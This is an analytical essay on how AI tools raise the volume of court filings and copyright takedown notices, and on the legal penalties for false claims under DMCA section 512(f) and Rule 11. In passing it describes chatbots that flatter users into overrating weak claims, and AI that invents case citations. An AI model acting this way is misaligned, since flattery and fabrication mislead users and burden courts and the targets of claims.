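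According to the report, judges have to read long accounts that often don't match the facts. Claimants are slow to answer the court's questions and may reply with another long AI-written brief containing new faulty references. Some trust the chatbot's legal opinion more than the court's. Schmitz and colleagues mention letters of over 4,000 pages to German social courts. Judges can't skip such material because, as the German judges' association NRV (2026) points out, they must examine it carefully even when AI wrote it.

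At Gelsenkirchen's social court, new cases rose from 6,636 to 7,653 in 2025 and applications for urgent rulings from 474 to 671. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) describes AI use as moderate but clearly growing. It notes that this is an estimate from judges' experience, since people rarely say they used AI. The judges suspect it most in disputes over basic income support and much less in pension cases. In Hesse, income support cases rose by 42% and pension cases by only 9%, which is consistent with the judges' suspicion. But hardship and benefit reform would also affect income support more than pensions, so the pattern can't establish whether AI caused the difference.

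Longer records give another reason for caution. Hesse's courts received 27,879 cases in 2018, far more than in 2025, and Gelsenkirchen had 814 urgent applications in 2017. Caseloads in these courts rise and fall with the law and the economy, so a steep rise from a low point can look more unusual than it is.

The evidence for AI's influence is strongest for urgent applications, which ask a court to order payment before it has fully decided the dispute. In Hesse, they grew from 15% of new cases in 2025 to 23% in early 2026. Those shares imply about 1,400 urgent applications in the first quarter of 2026, nearly twice the quarterly average for 2025. The president of the Sozialgericht Duisburg writes in the court's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) that much suggests AI was largely responsible for a sudden jump in urgent applications there. By November 2026, the state justice ministers were calling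 for measures against AI-written urgent applications, according to taz (2026).

The effect may be limited to certain courts. In a 2026 Bundestag document, the federal government said it knew people were using AI to write briefs in other branches of the judiciary but had no concrete evidence of an increase.

### Access to justice and the burden on courts

These figures could mean that people with real grievances can finally bring them. In Germany they often have no other help. About 1,600 lawyers specialize in social law, compared with more than 11,300 in employment law, and Hesse's higher court says the low flat fees make it hard for claimants to find anyone to take their case. The court sees this as one reason AI is so common in benefit disputes. In the US, pro se cases have grown without a matching fall in lawyers' cases, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would otherwise not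 have sued, as does the high share of first-time filers among AI-flagged complaints. Zhang and colleagues add that in 2025 household spending on legal services was 12% above its earlier trend, so people in general were not giving up on lawyers.

The new plaintiffs aren't mainly the poorest. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of pro se plaintiffs who had the filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Because the total grew, the number with a waiver still rose by about 30%, from roughly 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter, while the number without one rose by about 70%. AI seems to have helped both groups.

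People who get into court don't always get a remedy, and Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI has so far expanded "access to drafting" more than access to justice. Being heard has some value even to people who lose, and some litigants settle. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of pro se cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, while the number that judges dismissed rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or roughly one additional settlement for every two or three additional dismissals. A settlement often means that the plaintiff received something, but it doesn't prove that the claim was sound, because a defendant may pay a small sum just to avoid legal costs.

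The view that AI-written filings are a burden relies on the same growth in cases, along with longer briefs, additional docket entries and the higher dismissal rate for AI-flagged complaints. Its weak point is that delays have hardly appeared yet. At Duisburg's court, the average case length fell from 14.8 months to 13.65 in 2025. In Hesse, the average lawsuit took 20.7 months, up from 20.0, and pending cases grew by about 2%. These figures stop at the end of 2025, before the 46% rise in Hesse.

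The two readings are compatible, since a sound claim also takes a judge's time. Knowing whether the new claims are weaker than the old ones would help to decide between them, but the evidence is mixed. Outcomes for pro se cases as a whole have barely changed, which suggests that the additional cases are about as strong as earlier ones. But pro se litigants seldom won before AI either, so matching the earlier cases is a low standard. Cohen-Sasson's comparison suggests that the AI-written cases are somewhat weaker, although part of that gap may be due to timing.

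None of these studies measures the cost to defendants. In German social courts the defendant is usually a public agency. Many US civil rights cases are also against public bodies, but foreclosure, consumer credit and employment cases are mostly against lenders and employers, some of them small. A case that ends before the defendant files an answer can still be expensive, because a lawyer may have to write a motion to dismiss. Costs may therefore have varied widely among defendants in the 47.8% of AI-flagged cases that ended this early.

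## What takedown error rates predict about AI agents

Software made takedown notices almost free to send, and rightsholders responded by sending billions. If AI agents make other kinds of claims almost free to file, the takedown record is the closest thing to a precedent. How much it predicts depends on who finds it worthwhile to file and what happens to wrong claims afterwards.

### When filing pays

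A claimant who cares only about money files when

*p* × *B* > *c* + *q* × *S*

Here *p* is the chance that the claim succeeds, *B* the benefit if it does, *c* the cost of filing, *q* the chance of a penalty and *S* the size of that penalty. Schmitz and colleagues use a similar model for public services. They note that it often describes a whole population well, although individuals often depart from it, for example because of stigma.

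Suppose a successful takedown is worth $2 to the claimant (the dollar figures here are invented). If a notice costs $1 to prepare and carries no risk of a penalty, filing pays only when the chance of success is above 50%. If the cost falls to one cent, a chance above 0.5% is enough. A $10,000 penalty imposed on one notice in 100,000 would then add ten cents to the expected cost of each notice and raise the required chance of success to 5.5%.

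In general, filing pays when *p* is greater than (*c* + *q* × *S*) / *B*. As *c* approaches zero, this threshold approaches *q* × *S* / *B*, leaving the expected penalty as the only deterrent to weak claims. That deterrent nearly disappears if *q* is also tiny.

A claim's chance of success, *p*, can differ from the chance that the claim is right. At a service that approves nearly every notice, even a wrong claim has a high *p*. A baseless claim will probably fail in court, so merit still matters there to a claimant who weighs the odds, even when drafting is free. But claimants decide whether to file based on their own estimate of *p*, and a chatbot that flatters its user can raise that estimate without improving the case.

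Payment per filing removes even this check. A filing service that earns a fixed fee per notice profits whenever the fee exceeds its costs plus its expected penalty, whether or not the notice succeeds. A company that takes a share of the winnings is paid only when a claim succeeds. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of claims management companies, which file compensation claims for delayed flights in bulk. Such a company has a reason to drop hopeless claims, though a weak one if each costs a cent to send.

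Easier filing also lets in valid claims. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, argues that the barriers keeping people with valid grievances out of court also keep out people who sue to harass. Removing the barriers should bring more of both kinds of lawsuit, and Arbel thinks nobody can confidently predict the net effect.

Matching programs already report pirate links in bulk at almost no cost, so agents can't make this reporting much cheaper. Claims should grow where writing, form-filling or legal knowledge used to hold people back. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk at services that pay well and are complicated to apply to, such as courts and tax offices. A fivefold rise in claims is therefore more plausible for YouTube's public webform or a small claims court than for Google Search.

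### How many wrongful removals remain

On a platform that acts first, the number of wrongful removals that nobody corrects is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d* × *w*)

where *N* is the number of claims, *e* the error rate, *r* the share of wrong claims that the platform screens out, *d* the share of the remainder that targets contest, and *w* the share of those contests that targets win.

The numbers in the table are invented. In every row, the platform screens out 10% of wrong claims, and targets win 65% of their contests.

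| Scenario | Claims | Error rate | Share contested | Wrongful removals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching programs | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1% | about 44,700 |
| Agents file five times as much and make half as many errors per claim | 5,000,000 | 2.5% | 1% | about 111,800 |
| The same, but targets have agents too | 5,000,000 | 2.5% | 50% | about 75,900 |

For the first row, the calculation is

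1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.65) ≈ 44,700.

Agents in the second row have half the error rate of matching programs but cause two and a half times as many wrongful removals because they file five times as many claims. To keep the total at 44,700, they would need an error rate of 1%, or about 1.5% if half the targets contested the claims. Alternatively, the platform would have to catch 64% of wrong claims instead of 10%.

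A fairer appeals process would achieve very little while so few targets use it, and raising the share who contest would matter far more. If targets in the first row won all of their contests instead of 65%, only about 160 more removals would be reversed.

The formula leaves out the benefit to claimants. Agents in the second row file about 3.9 million more correct claims than the matching programs did, and a publisher might reasonably think that worth some additional mistakes. But most of the people harmed by the mistakes don't benefit from the correct claims.

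It also treats the five quantities as independent, which they probably aren't. Additional claims may be weaker than the ones people already thought worth filing, so *e* could rise with *N*. Well-written false claims could lower *r*. Targets who contest now probably have the clearest cases, so *w* might fall as more targets contest. If *w* fell to 40% in the third row, 90,000 wrongful removals would remain.

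### Why courts need a different measure

If a court receives 1,000 baseless complaints a year and takes three hours to reject each one, it spends 3,000 hours on them. The formula still gives zero, because no wrong claim succeeds. For an institution that reviews claims before acting, the burden is the number of filings multiplied by the work each one requires.

Both factors have been rising in US federal courts. For pro se litigants, Shah and Levy found 87% more cases and 38% more docket entries per case by mid-2025. The same increases would raise the imaginary court's workload from 3,000 hours to about 7,700. This assumes that work grows in proportion to docket entries, which is only roughly true because some entries take a minute and others a week.

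TechSpot, drawing on a New York Times report, describes a Minnesota man who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a judge. The court dismissed his first, handwritten complaint within a month. Three months later he used ChatGPT and Claude to produce a typed complaint with 50 additional filings, and the court dismissed that one too. No wrong claim succeeded, but staff had to read and enter every document in the second batch. The $405 filing fee did not limit the paperwork, because a plaintiff pays it once per case.

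Delays have hardly appeared in the US figures, but Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for employment disputes, already reports them. In *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, Tomlinson and Meers (2026) quote its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, as saying that it used to receive a little over 30,000 matters a year. It received about 44,000 in 2024–25 and expected 50,000 to 55,000 the following year. Cases were taking longer despite efforts to add capacity. Hatcher considers AI the main cause, but Tomlinson and Meers think it is not yet clear how much AI is responsible.

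Courts have fewer ways to cope with a surge in volume than other institutions do. Shah and Levy mention *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that temporarily closed to submissions in 2023 after AI helped produce five times the usual number. A federal court can't stop accepting lawsuits, and only Congress can create more judgeships. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect judges to take longer or to delegate more to assistants.

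Arbel worries that judges and legislatures will respond less visibly, by raising procedural hurdles or narrowing the rights themselves. They have often done this when cases multiplied in the past, which Arbel compares to adjusting a thermostat. A worker with a sound claim might then get into court thanks to AI but lose under a stricter standard that the court adopted because of other people's AI-assisted claims. Weak claims can therefore harm unrelated people even when courts correctly reject those claims.

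### Matching programs and agents compared

| | Matching program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more claim | Close to zero | Close to zero for the drafting, plus any fee |
| Where it can file | Where someone has set it up to file | Potentially anywhere with a web form or an email address |
| What it can check | Titles, names or fingerprints | Also the page itself, public records and the client's documents |
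| Typical mistake | One bad match, repeated thousands of times | A plausible but wrong judgment, or an invented fact |
| After a refusal | Stops, or sends the same claim again | Can rewrite the claim or try another institution |
| Use to the target | None | Can explain the claim and draft a reply |

Takedown errors should best predict errors by AI agents where the cause was money rather than technology. Payment per notice rewards volume whatever software produces the notices. Weak penalties should also remain a problem, since a sender who faces no consequences for using error-prone software has no more to fear from using an error-prone agent.

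The row on checking gives the best reason to doubt the analogy. HBO's filing service reported a page of results for "real estate agent" because its program never checked the page. An AI agent could check, but it will do so only if someone wants it to. *Modeling Frivolous Suits*, a law journal article from well before language models, develops a model of why plaintiffs may sue without investigating even when they could.

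The filing condition suggests one reason. In the earlier example, the claimant's expected cost per claim is 11 cents, including the penalty. If 5% of the claims are wrong and all of those fail, checking every claim would save an average of 0.55 cents per claim, so it is worthwhile only if a check costs less than that. If wrong claims succeed half the time, this claimant would lose money by checking even if checks were free, because dropping a wrong claim saves 11 cents but gives up an expected dollar.

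Agents make checking cheaper, but cheap filing makes checking less valuable to the person who would pay for it. Many claimants care about more than money, and a large publisher has a reputation to protect, but price competition among filing services will not by itself produce careful agents.

Court fees and judges are a stronger barrier. With a $405 fee and a 5% chance of success, a lawsuit makes financial sense only if winning is worth more than $8,100, even if an agent drafts everything for free. But federal courts waive the fee for many poorer plaintiffs, and German social courts charge none. According to Shah and Levy, the median fee in US state courts is about half the federal fee. They expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts because the fees are lower and the rules are simpler.

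### Agents working for targets

Few targets of takedowns contest them, and the same is true of people sued over debts. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants in US debt collection cases lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit and responding isn't complicated. New York has a form with boxes to tick, but most people would need someone to explain the box for invoking "laches", a defense based on the claimant's unreasonable delay.

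Software handles problems like missing explanations and missed deadlines well. An agent could explain the form, compare the claimed debt with bank records and send the reply before the deadline. It could also have helped Samantha Shokin, whose counter-notices YouTube refused because they didn't explain her right to the recording.

The same general-purpose chatbots are open to both sides, so *Automating Extortion* seems too pessimistic in predicting that small businesses and independent artists won't have AI tools to match those used against them. The claimant's advantage comes more from preparation, because someone who files thousands of claims can refine one system over all of them, while the target faces the problem once and on a deadline.

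The law can also be an obstacle, because many US states forbid anyone but a lawyer to apply the law to a person's circumstances. Upsolve, a nonprofit that trained volunteers to help people with New York's debt form, won a court order protecting its work and then lost it on appeal. Curl and colleagues say it is unclear how these rules apply to AI, which may deter organizations from offering tools to people who can't pay. Agents also can't remove the main risks of a counter-notice, such as giving the claimant an address.

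So far, AI's clearest effect in court is on the claimant's side, since plaintiffs account for almost all the growth in pro se cases. But this is a poor test of whether AI helps defendants, who don't choose to be in court. The number of defendants without a lawyer depends on how many people claimants sue and reveals little about how well those people respond. Debt cases are also mostly in state courts, where Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* says companies are using AI to file them.

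Targets with bad defenses would get the same help. Suppose that in the third scenario of the worked example, half the targets of correct claims also objected. The platform would receive about 2.4 million objections to correct claims and only 56,000 to wrong ones. Operators of pirate sites would rather not give their addresses, so the real share would be lower. But even if only 5% of these targets objected, bad objections would outnumber good ones by more than four to one. The platform would then have a reason to distrust all objections, which could lower *w* for people with good defenses.

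In court, defendants who are better equipped to contest claims would prevent some wrongful judgments, but they would also add to the workload. A default judgment is quick because nobody argues, so the backlog could grow if a larger share of cases were contested. Curl and colleagues expect an arms race, in which each side has to do more work to reach the result it would have reached anyway. They cite the exchange of documents before trial. Digital search might have made this cheaper, but there were far more documents to search, and litigation stayed expensive.

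### Could agents make claims more accurate?

The best evidence that they could comes from computer security. Volunteers maintain curl, a free data transfer program used in a vast number of devices, and outsiders send them reports of possible security flaws. Like a court, the project has to examine each report before acting on it. At the height of a flood of AI-written reports, OSnews quoted curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, as saying that the project had yet to see a valid one. The project ended its cash reward program on February 1, 2026.

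Within about two months, the reports had improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), posted on April 22, Stenberg writes that almost every report now involves AI and that junk is no longer a problem. The project confirms 15–16% of reports as real vulnerabilities, at least as many as in 2024 proportionally, and more of the others now identify a real bug. Developers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they had noticed the same trend.

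If copyright agents improved in the same way, many of the errors in the takedown record would disappear. A competent model that opened the link could catch most requests that name the wrong work or have nothing to do with copyright. Honest rightsholders would welcome this, because a company like HBO gains nothing from removing an unrelated page about estate agents. The court data are compatible with some improvement. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's figures as showing that pro se litigants lose 6% less than before ChatGPT and settle 3% more, though the share of cases that judges dismissed also rose slightly.

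But curl also shows why accuracy alone may not be enough. According to a post quoted in Willison (2026), reports were arriving by late May at four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg described unprecedented pressure on the team. For every 100 reports in 2024, about 15 were confirmed vulnerabilities. There would now be roughly 450 reports in place of those 100, with about 70 confirmed and 380 not. The share of confirmed reports has recovered, but the volunteers have over four times as many unconfirmed reports to work through.

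Models got better, but the project had also stopped paying for reports shortly before the improvement, which may have driven off people who were sending junk in the hope of a reward. If ending the payments caused much of the improvement, copyright claims would not improve as much while clients keep paying for volume. However, the number of reports rose after the payments ended, which suggests that better tools were a large part of the cause.

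Security flaws are also easier to verify than infringement. A researcher can run the code and show that it fails, but no one can tell from a web page whether its owner bought a license, and fair use is often a matter of judgment. Greater accuracy also doesn't prevent deliberately false claims. Suppose that the 5% error rate in the worked example is made up of 3% honest mistakes and 2% lies. If agents eliminated every honest mistake but filed five times as many claims, 2% of them still lies, about 89,400 wrongful removals would still stand, twice the original number.

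### What would settle it

The takedown record supports the prediction that, on platforms that remove content before checking claims, a smaller share of agents' claims will be wrong but more wrongful removals will go uncorrected. Researchers could test both parts of this prediction.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and error rate | Check random samples of claims from agents, matching programs and people, all about the same kinds of page | Errors per claim fall faster than the number of claims rises |
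| Screening | Have consenting account holders receive planted false claims, and count how many the platform stops | Platforms catch most false claims, including well-written ones |
| Contests | Offer AI help to a random half of targets and compare how many respond and win | Targets with valid defenses respond far more often and usually win |
| Work for courts | Record staff and judge hours per case, along with waiting times | Total hours stay level although filings grow |

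The samples would have to include undisputed claims, and someone would have to know which claims came from agents. Schmitz and colleagues propose using data from agent providers and user surveys. Australia's Fair Work Commission is adding a question about AI to its forms. The answers will be incomplete, but researchers could compare them with the outcome of each case.

For courts, the largest gap in the evidence is whether the new claims have merit. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* notes that some people have won cases with AI's help but that no database tracks how many. Cohen-Sasson proposes having experts judge the merit of a sample of complaints, and running experiments in which lay people prepare cases with a language model. The experts should not know which complaints involved AI, and the sample should include complaints from before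 2022. If the recent complaints proved as strong as the older ones, most of the growth in filings would come from people who had valid claims but previously couldn't afford to bring them.

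## Legal penalties for filing a false claim

The expected penalty that deters weak takedown notices comes mainly from section 512(f) of the DMCA, which lets people sue over a false notice. For federal lawsuits, it comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Section 512(f) liability depends on what the sender believed, while Rule 11 liability depends on what the filer should have checked. This difference matters most when a program files claims that nobody has looked at.

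### What a target has to prove

Judge Holcomb (2021), in *Enttech Media Group LLC v. Okularity, Inc*, lists three elements of a claim under section 512(f):

1. The sender knowingly and materially misrepresented that the material infringed copyright.
2. The service relied on that misrepresentation.
3. The target suffered an injury as a result.

A false statement is material if it affects what the service does, so a removal is usually strong evidence of both materiality and reliance. The reliance element also protects senders whose notices don't lead to a removal. Enforcity's unusable reports led to none, so Automattic probably couldn't use section 512(f) to recover the cost of checking them, even if it could prove that Enforcity knew they were false.

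The injury needed to recover damages can be small. The Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music* allows a token award to a target who has lost no money. Goldman's *Copyright Battles Over City Council Videos* (2025) describes another case, in which the court allowed a claim for damages to go to trial based on the costs of a replacement website, a consultant to prepare counter-notices, and attorneys' fees.

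Most claims fail on the word "knowingly".

### How courts came to accept unreasonable beliefs

An early ruling favored the targets of takedown notices. In 2004 a federal court in California found Diebold, a maker of voting machines, liable for using such notices against people who had published its leaked emails. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Court Holds Diebold Liable for Misleading DMCA Takedown Notices* (2004) explains that the ruling made a sender liable if it knew or should have known that it was misrepresenting the facts.

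Later that year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the "should have known" test in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America*. It held that a sender is not liable for an honest mistake, even an unreasonable one. The court reasoned that Congress could easily have required senders to be reasonable, but had penalized only knowing misrepresentation.

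*Lenz* added a duty to consider fair use. Stephanie Lenz had posted a 29-second video of her children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant in Universal's legal department searched YouTube for Prince songs every day and decided whether the song was the focus of each video, using guidelines that didn't mention fair use. The assistant included Lenz's video in a notice listing more than 200 videos.

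The Ninth Circuit held that fair use is a use "authorized by the law", so a sender must consider it before stating in good faith that a use is unauthorized. A sender is liable if it ignores fair use, but not if it considers fair use and sincerely reaches the wrong answer. "Lip service" doesn't protect a sender that only pretends to have formed a belief.

In August 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts showed how little consideration may be enough. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, had posted clips of local government meetings recorded by WCAC, the public access television station. In September 2023, WCAC sent three notices against fifteen videos, and YouTube temporarily disabled the whole channel days before a local election.

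The WCAC employee responsible, Chris Wangler, had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. He decided that some of the group's short clips might be fair use but that excerpts without editing or commentary were not, and WCAC reported only the latter. Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* quotes the court's conclusion that the analysis "may have been deficient" but that Wangler had not intentionally ignored fair use. The court therefore ruled for WCAC without a trial. It found the alleged wish to censor critics irrelevant because Wangler had considered fair use and believed it didn't apply.

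EFF, which represents Channel 781, had argued that a belief must be reasonable as well as sincere. It objects that Wangler overlooked basic points in the group's favor, including that the clips were short and the recordings factual. It also says the ruling reduces the duty to consider fair use to "a box-checking exercise". EFF thinks that even under the subjective test, a jury could have doubted Wangler's sincerity, because WCAC had objected to the use of its footage to criticize local officials. EFF said in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (September 3, 2026) that it plans to appeal to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts.

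EFF is right about the practical effect, but the court's reading fits the statute's wording better. Congress probably would not have written "knowingly" if it wanted to punish carelessness. A reasonableness test would also expose senders to damages over close questions of fair use, on which even judges disagree. That concern is weaker when the sender named the wrong work, because a quick check would have prevented the error.

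Courts usually apply the subjective test, but not always. *Moonbug* treated carelessness as enough for liability, and the Massachusetts judge disagreed with that decision in a footnote. The subjective test protects aggressive readings of copyright as well as careless ones. *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (Goldman, 2025) describes a company that registered a two-dimensional drawing and then reported a competitor's physical products. The court found no bad faith in the company's view of what its copyright covered.

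### When nobody looked at the material

Wangler and Universal's assistant each watched the videos that their employers later reported. No one does this at a filing service that sends a million notices a day, yet each notice states that "the complaining party" believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized.

Rightsholders can argue that a company has a good-faith belief in its claims if it trusts a well-designed system. Warner Bros. used this defense after it and other studios sued the file-hosting site Hotfile for infringement and Hotfile countersued Warner under section 512(f). Techdirt's *Hotfile Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Studios, Countersues Warner Bros* (2011) reports an allegation that Warner had deleted every file with "the box" in its name to protect its film *The Box*. According to Hotfile, Warner said it had relied in good faith on its "overall system" and corrected the errors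 it found.

The Ninth Circuit's original *Lenz* opinion of 2015 seemed to endorse automated review. It suggested that a program could make a "first cut", with people reviewing what little remained (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016). The court deleted this passage when it amended the opinion in March 2016, along with a statement that considering fair use "need not be searching or intensive", according to Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby DMCA Notice and Takedown*. Plagiarism Today still reads *Lenz* as allowing automated notices if the algorithm considers fair use in some way. That reading may turn out to be the law, but the amended opinion neither approves nor forbids such notices.

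Hotfile argued that general confidence in a program is not a belief about any particular file. Judge Milan Smith's partial dissent in *Lenz* is the best legal support for this view. He pointed out that under the old law of fraud, a person who asserts something while knowing they have no basis for it has made a knowing misrepresentation. By that reasoning, a company that says it believes a video infringes is liable if it knows it has never considered whether the video is fair use.

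Under Smith's reasoning, a person might not have to look at every link, since a program might supply the missing basis. Requiring human review of every link would also be expensive. Spending ten seconds on each of the 5 billion links that senders reported to Google in 2025 would take about 14 million hours, or a year's full-time work for roughly 7,000 people. Most of those links pointed to suspected pirate copies, where fair use is rarely in question.

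Another argument is that senders may use automated review, but are willfully blind if they ignore its known error rate. Courthouse News reports that EFF accused Warner of using an "automated dragnet technique" that Warner knew was flawed. Under the Supreme Court's test, a person is willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. *Lenz* allows targets to use this theory, but Lenz herself couldn't, because she had no evidence that Universal thought her video was probably fair use.

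The first part of the test is hard to meet with an average error rate. If a service sends a million notices and knows that 5% are wrong, it can be practically certain that about 50,000 are false, but any one notice is still 95% likely to be right. The argument is much stronger for a group of notices that the sender knows to be mostly wrong. For example, once Automattic had told Enforcity that its reports pointed to nothing, Enforcity had good reason to expect the next batch to be wrong too. If that batch had led to lawful pages being removed and Enforcity had still refused to open the links, a court might have found willful blindness.

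Courts sometimes accept willful blindness as a basis for liability. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* describes a dispute between two medical suppliers in which the judge saw no real sign of copying beyond what medicine and the law required. The judge left a jury to decide whether the sender had believed its claim or been willfully blind. In *Global Brothers v. Golby* (2025), a rare outright win, the losing party had sent a counter-notice rather than a takedown notice. He had relied on his suppliers' assurances that the books he sold were lawful, and the judge called this willful blindness. It would be odd if relying on a program protected a claimant when relying on a supplier can make the target of a takedown notice liable, but no appeals court has resolved the question.

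The case closest to an AI filing service is *Enttech*. Okularity used software to find celebrity photographs online and generate notices for photo agencies. *512(f) Claim Against Robo-Notice Sender Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2020) reports that Okularity sent Instagram 48 notices against ENTTech's *Paper* magazine. Instagram disabled the magazine's account, and Okularity then proposed a $1 million settlement. The notices contained several paragraphs of fair use analysis, but the text was identical for every photograph.

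Holcomb noted that no court had yet decided whether a target could sue over a notice that included such an analysis. He let the case continue because whether the sender had actually considered fair use was a question of fact. Okularity's side said that its head, Jon Nicolini, had reviewed every image before sending the notices, and produced a spreadsheet to support this. So Okularity was not arguing that using its software alone would count as considering fair use.

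In the *Hotfile* case, the court also refused to rule for Warner without a trial. But the passage that *Lenz* quotes refers to evidence that Warner "intentionally targeted files it knew it had no right to remove", which would be unlawful however it was done. The cases support liability for a sender that knowingly fails to consider fair use at all, and they leave room for liability based on willful blindness when the warning signs are specific. They don't establish that only a human can hold the belief, or that a program's review is enough.

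Language models could make it harder for targets to show that a sender only paid lip service to fair use. For each notice, a model can write a separate fair use analysis that mentions the actual video, so a target could no longer point to identical paragraphs as evidence. If a court accepted that analysis as the sender's own, the sender would have a fuller record than Wangler had, even if nobody had read the analysis.

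### What winners recover and why few sue

Suing over a false takedown notice rarely recovers enough money to justify the effort. In 2013 Automattic sued over a notice against Oliver Hotham, a student journalist who had published an interview with the group Straight Pride UK on his WordPress blog. According to Revision Legal's *WordPress Sues Over Bad Faith DMCA Takedown*, the group no longer liked its answers and used a copyright notice to get the article removed. Automattic and Hotham won by default because the defendant never responded. The court awarded about $25,000, mostly for attorneys' fees, but a defendant abroad who ignores a lawsuit may well not pay the judgment.

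Diebold paid $125,000 in its case, but under a standard more generous to plaintiffs than the one most courts use now. *Alper Automotive v. Day to Day Imports*, a rare plaintiff's victory at trial, involved sets of stickers. Goldman's *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!* reports sales of about 8.3 sets a day at an average profit of $8.46 per set, or roughly $70 a day. At that rate, it would take almost six days of profit to cover the $405 filing fee, before paying a lawyer.

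The subjective test works best against people who admit lying. Nicholas Minor, a YouTuber angry about a notice against one of his videos, posed as an employee of the game developer Bungie and sent YouTube 96 false requests. He confessed and did not oppose Bungie's motion, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington found him liable in *Bungie Inc v. Does 1-10* (2024). A contractor who negotiates over false strikes in writing, like the one in The Dog Book's Florida lawsuit, may leave similar evidence, but a filing service with a badly designed program usually won't.

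A target who sues also takes on new risks. The photo agencies in *Enttech* responded with a claim for copyright infringement. In another case, a court ordered the plaintiff in a section 512(f) suit to pay $91,000 to the defense. Courts have held that section 512(f) overrides some state-law claims, such as interference with business. A Texas judge ruled in September 2026 that it doesn't authorize injunctions, so a target can win damages for a false notice without getting a court order against future ones.

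The Copyright Claims Board offers a cheaper but limited route. Its *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim* explains that the Board can hear such claims only against people living in the United States, and that it awards only losses the target can prove. Many sellers of false claims work from abroad, and an uploader whose video earned no money may have no provable loss after it was offline for two weeks. As for criminal penalties, Goldman notes that nobody has ever been prosecuted for perjury over a false claim of ownership in a notice.

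### Rule 11 and the duty to check

Under Rule 11, a person who signs a federal court filing certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The filing must have factual support or be likely to gain it through investigation, must rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and must not serve an improper purpose such as harassment. Sincerity is not a defense, and Holcomb describes the test for a lawyer as what a competent attorney would consider reasonable.

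The *Enttech* case involved both standards. The photo agencies and Okularity asked for sanctions against ENTTech's lawyer, saying he had not investigated properly before accusing them of ignoring fair use. The judge told ENTTech to withdraw its complaint, correct it or explain what inquiry its lawyer had made. ENTTech filed a new version, and the defendants pointed out that it no longer alleged that Okularity submitted its notices automatically. The judge imposed no sanctions, but the lawyer had to answer for the quality of his research, while section 512(f) required only that the people who sent the notices sincerely believed their claims.

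A subjective test discourages filers from checking for mistakes, while a duty of inquiry encourages it. Under a subjective test, a filing service that checks a sample of its own notices and finds many errors has created evidence against itself, while a competitor that never checks can truthfully say it knew of none. Under a duty of inquiry, the competitor would be in more trouble, because failing to check is itself the violation.

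An objective duty also becomes more demanding as technology makes checks cheaper. Suppose that 5% of a program's notices are wrong and each wrongful removal costs the target $50. If checks caught every error, checking every notice would prevent an average loss of $2.50 per notice. Skipping the check could be reasonable if it took $5 of someone's time, but would be hard to defend if a model could do it for one cent. Under the subjective test, a cheaper check does not change the liability of a sender who chooses not to use it.

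The table compares how the two standards would probably treat the same conduct. The last column is hypothetical for takedown notices, because Rule 11 applies only to court filings.

| What the sender did | Section 512(f) | A duty of reasonable inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Lied about owning the work | Liable | Liable |
| Considered fair use sincerely but badly | Not liable, under the Channel 781 ruling | Liable if no reasonable person would have reached that view |
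| Let a program name the wrong work without opening the link | Probably not liable, if the sender didn't know | Liable if a cheap check would have caught the error |
| Continued after a specific warning that a batch was mostly wrong | Possibly liable for willful blindness | Liable |

### Litigants without lawyers and invented citations

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, although judges consider their lack of legal training when deciding what was reasonable. A judge might forgive them for misunderstanding a legal doctrine, but citing a case that doesn't exist is harder to excuse because checking usually requires only a search for its name.

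In the best-known sanction for AI-invented citations, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge said that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate. He found bad faith because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them. Some appeals courts require something close to bad faith when a judge considers sanctions without a request from the other side, so the Rule 11 standard isn't always purely objective.

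*Kruse v. Karlen*, a 2024 Missouri case, is a better example of liability for carelessness. A man representing himself on appeal filed a brief in which most of the citations were fictitious. He said he had hired an online consultant and hadn't known the consultant would use AI. The state appeals court still ordered him to pay $10,000 toward the other side's legal costs. The court applied Missouri's rules, not Rule 11, but the logic is the same, since he was responsible for checking the brief because he had signed it. Under a test like section 512(f)'s, his ignorance might have been a complete defense.

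Rule 11 has weaknesses as a deterrent. A party seeking sanctions must usually give the filer 21 days to withdraw the filing, so the filer can often drop a bad claim without penalty after the other side has paid to respond. Judges must also limit sanctions to what is needed to deter a repeat. A fine does little to deter someone who can't pay it. As the number of pro se cases rises, judges may not have time to investigate every doubtful filing.

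### Orders against vexatious litigants

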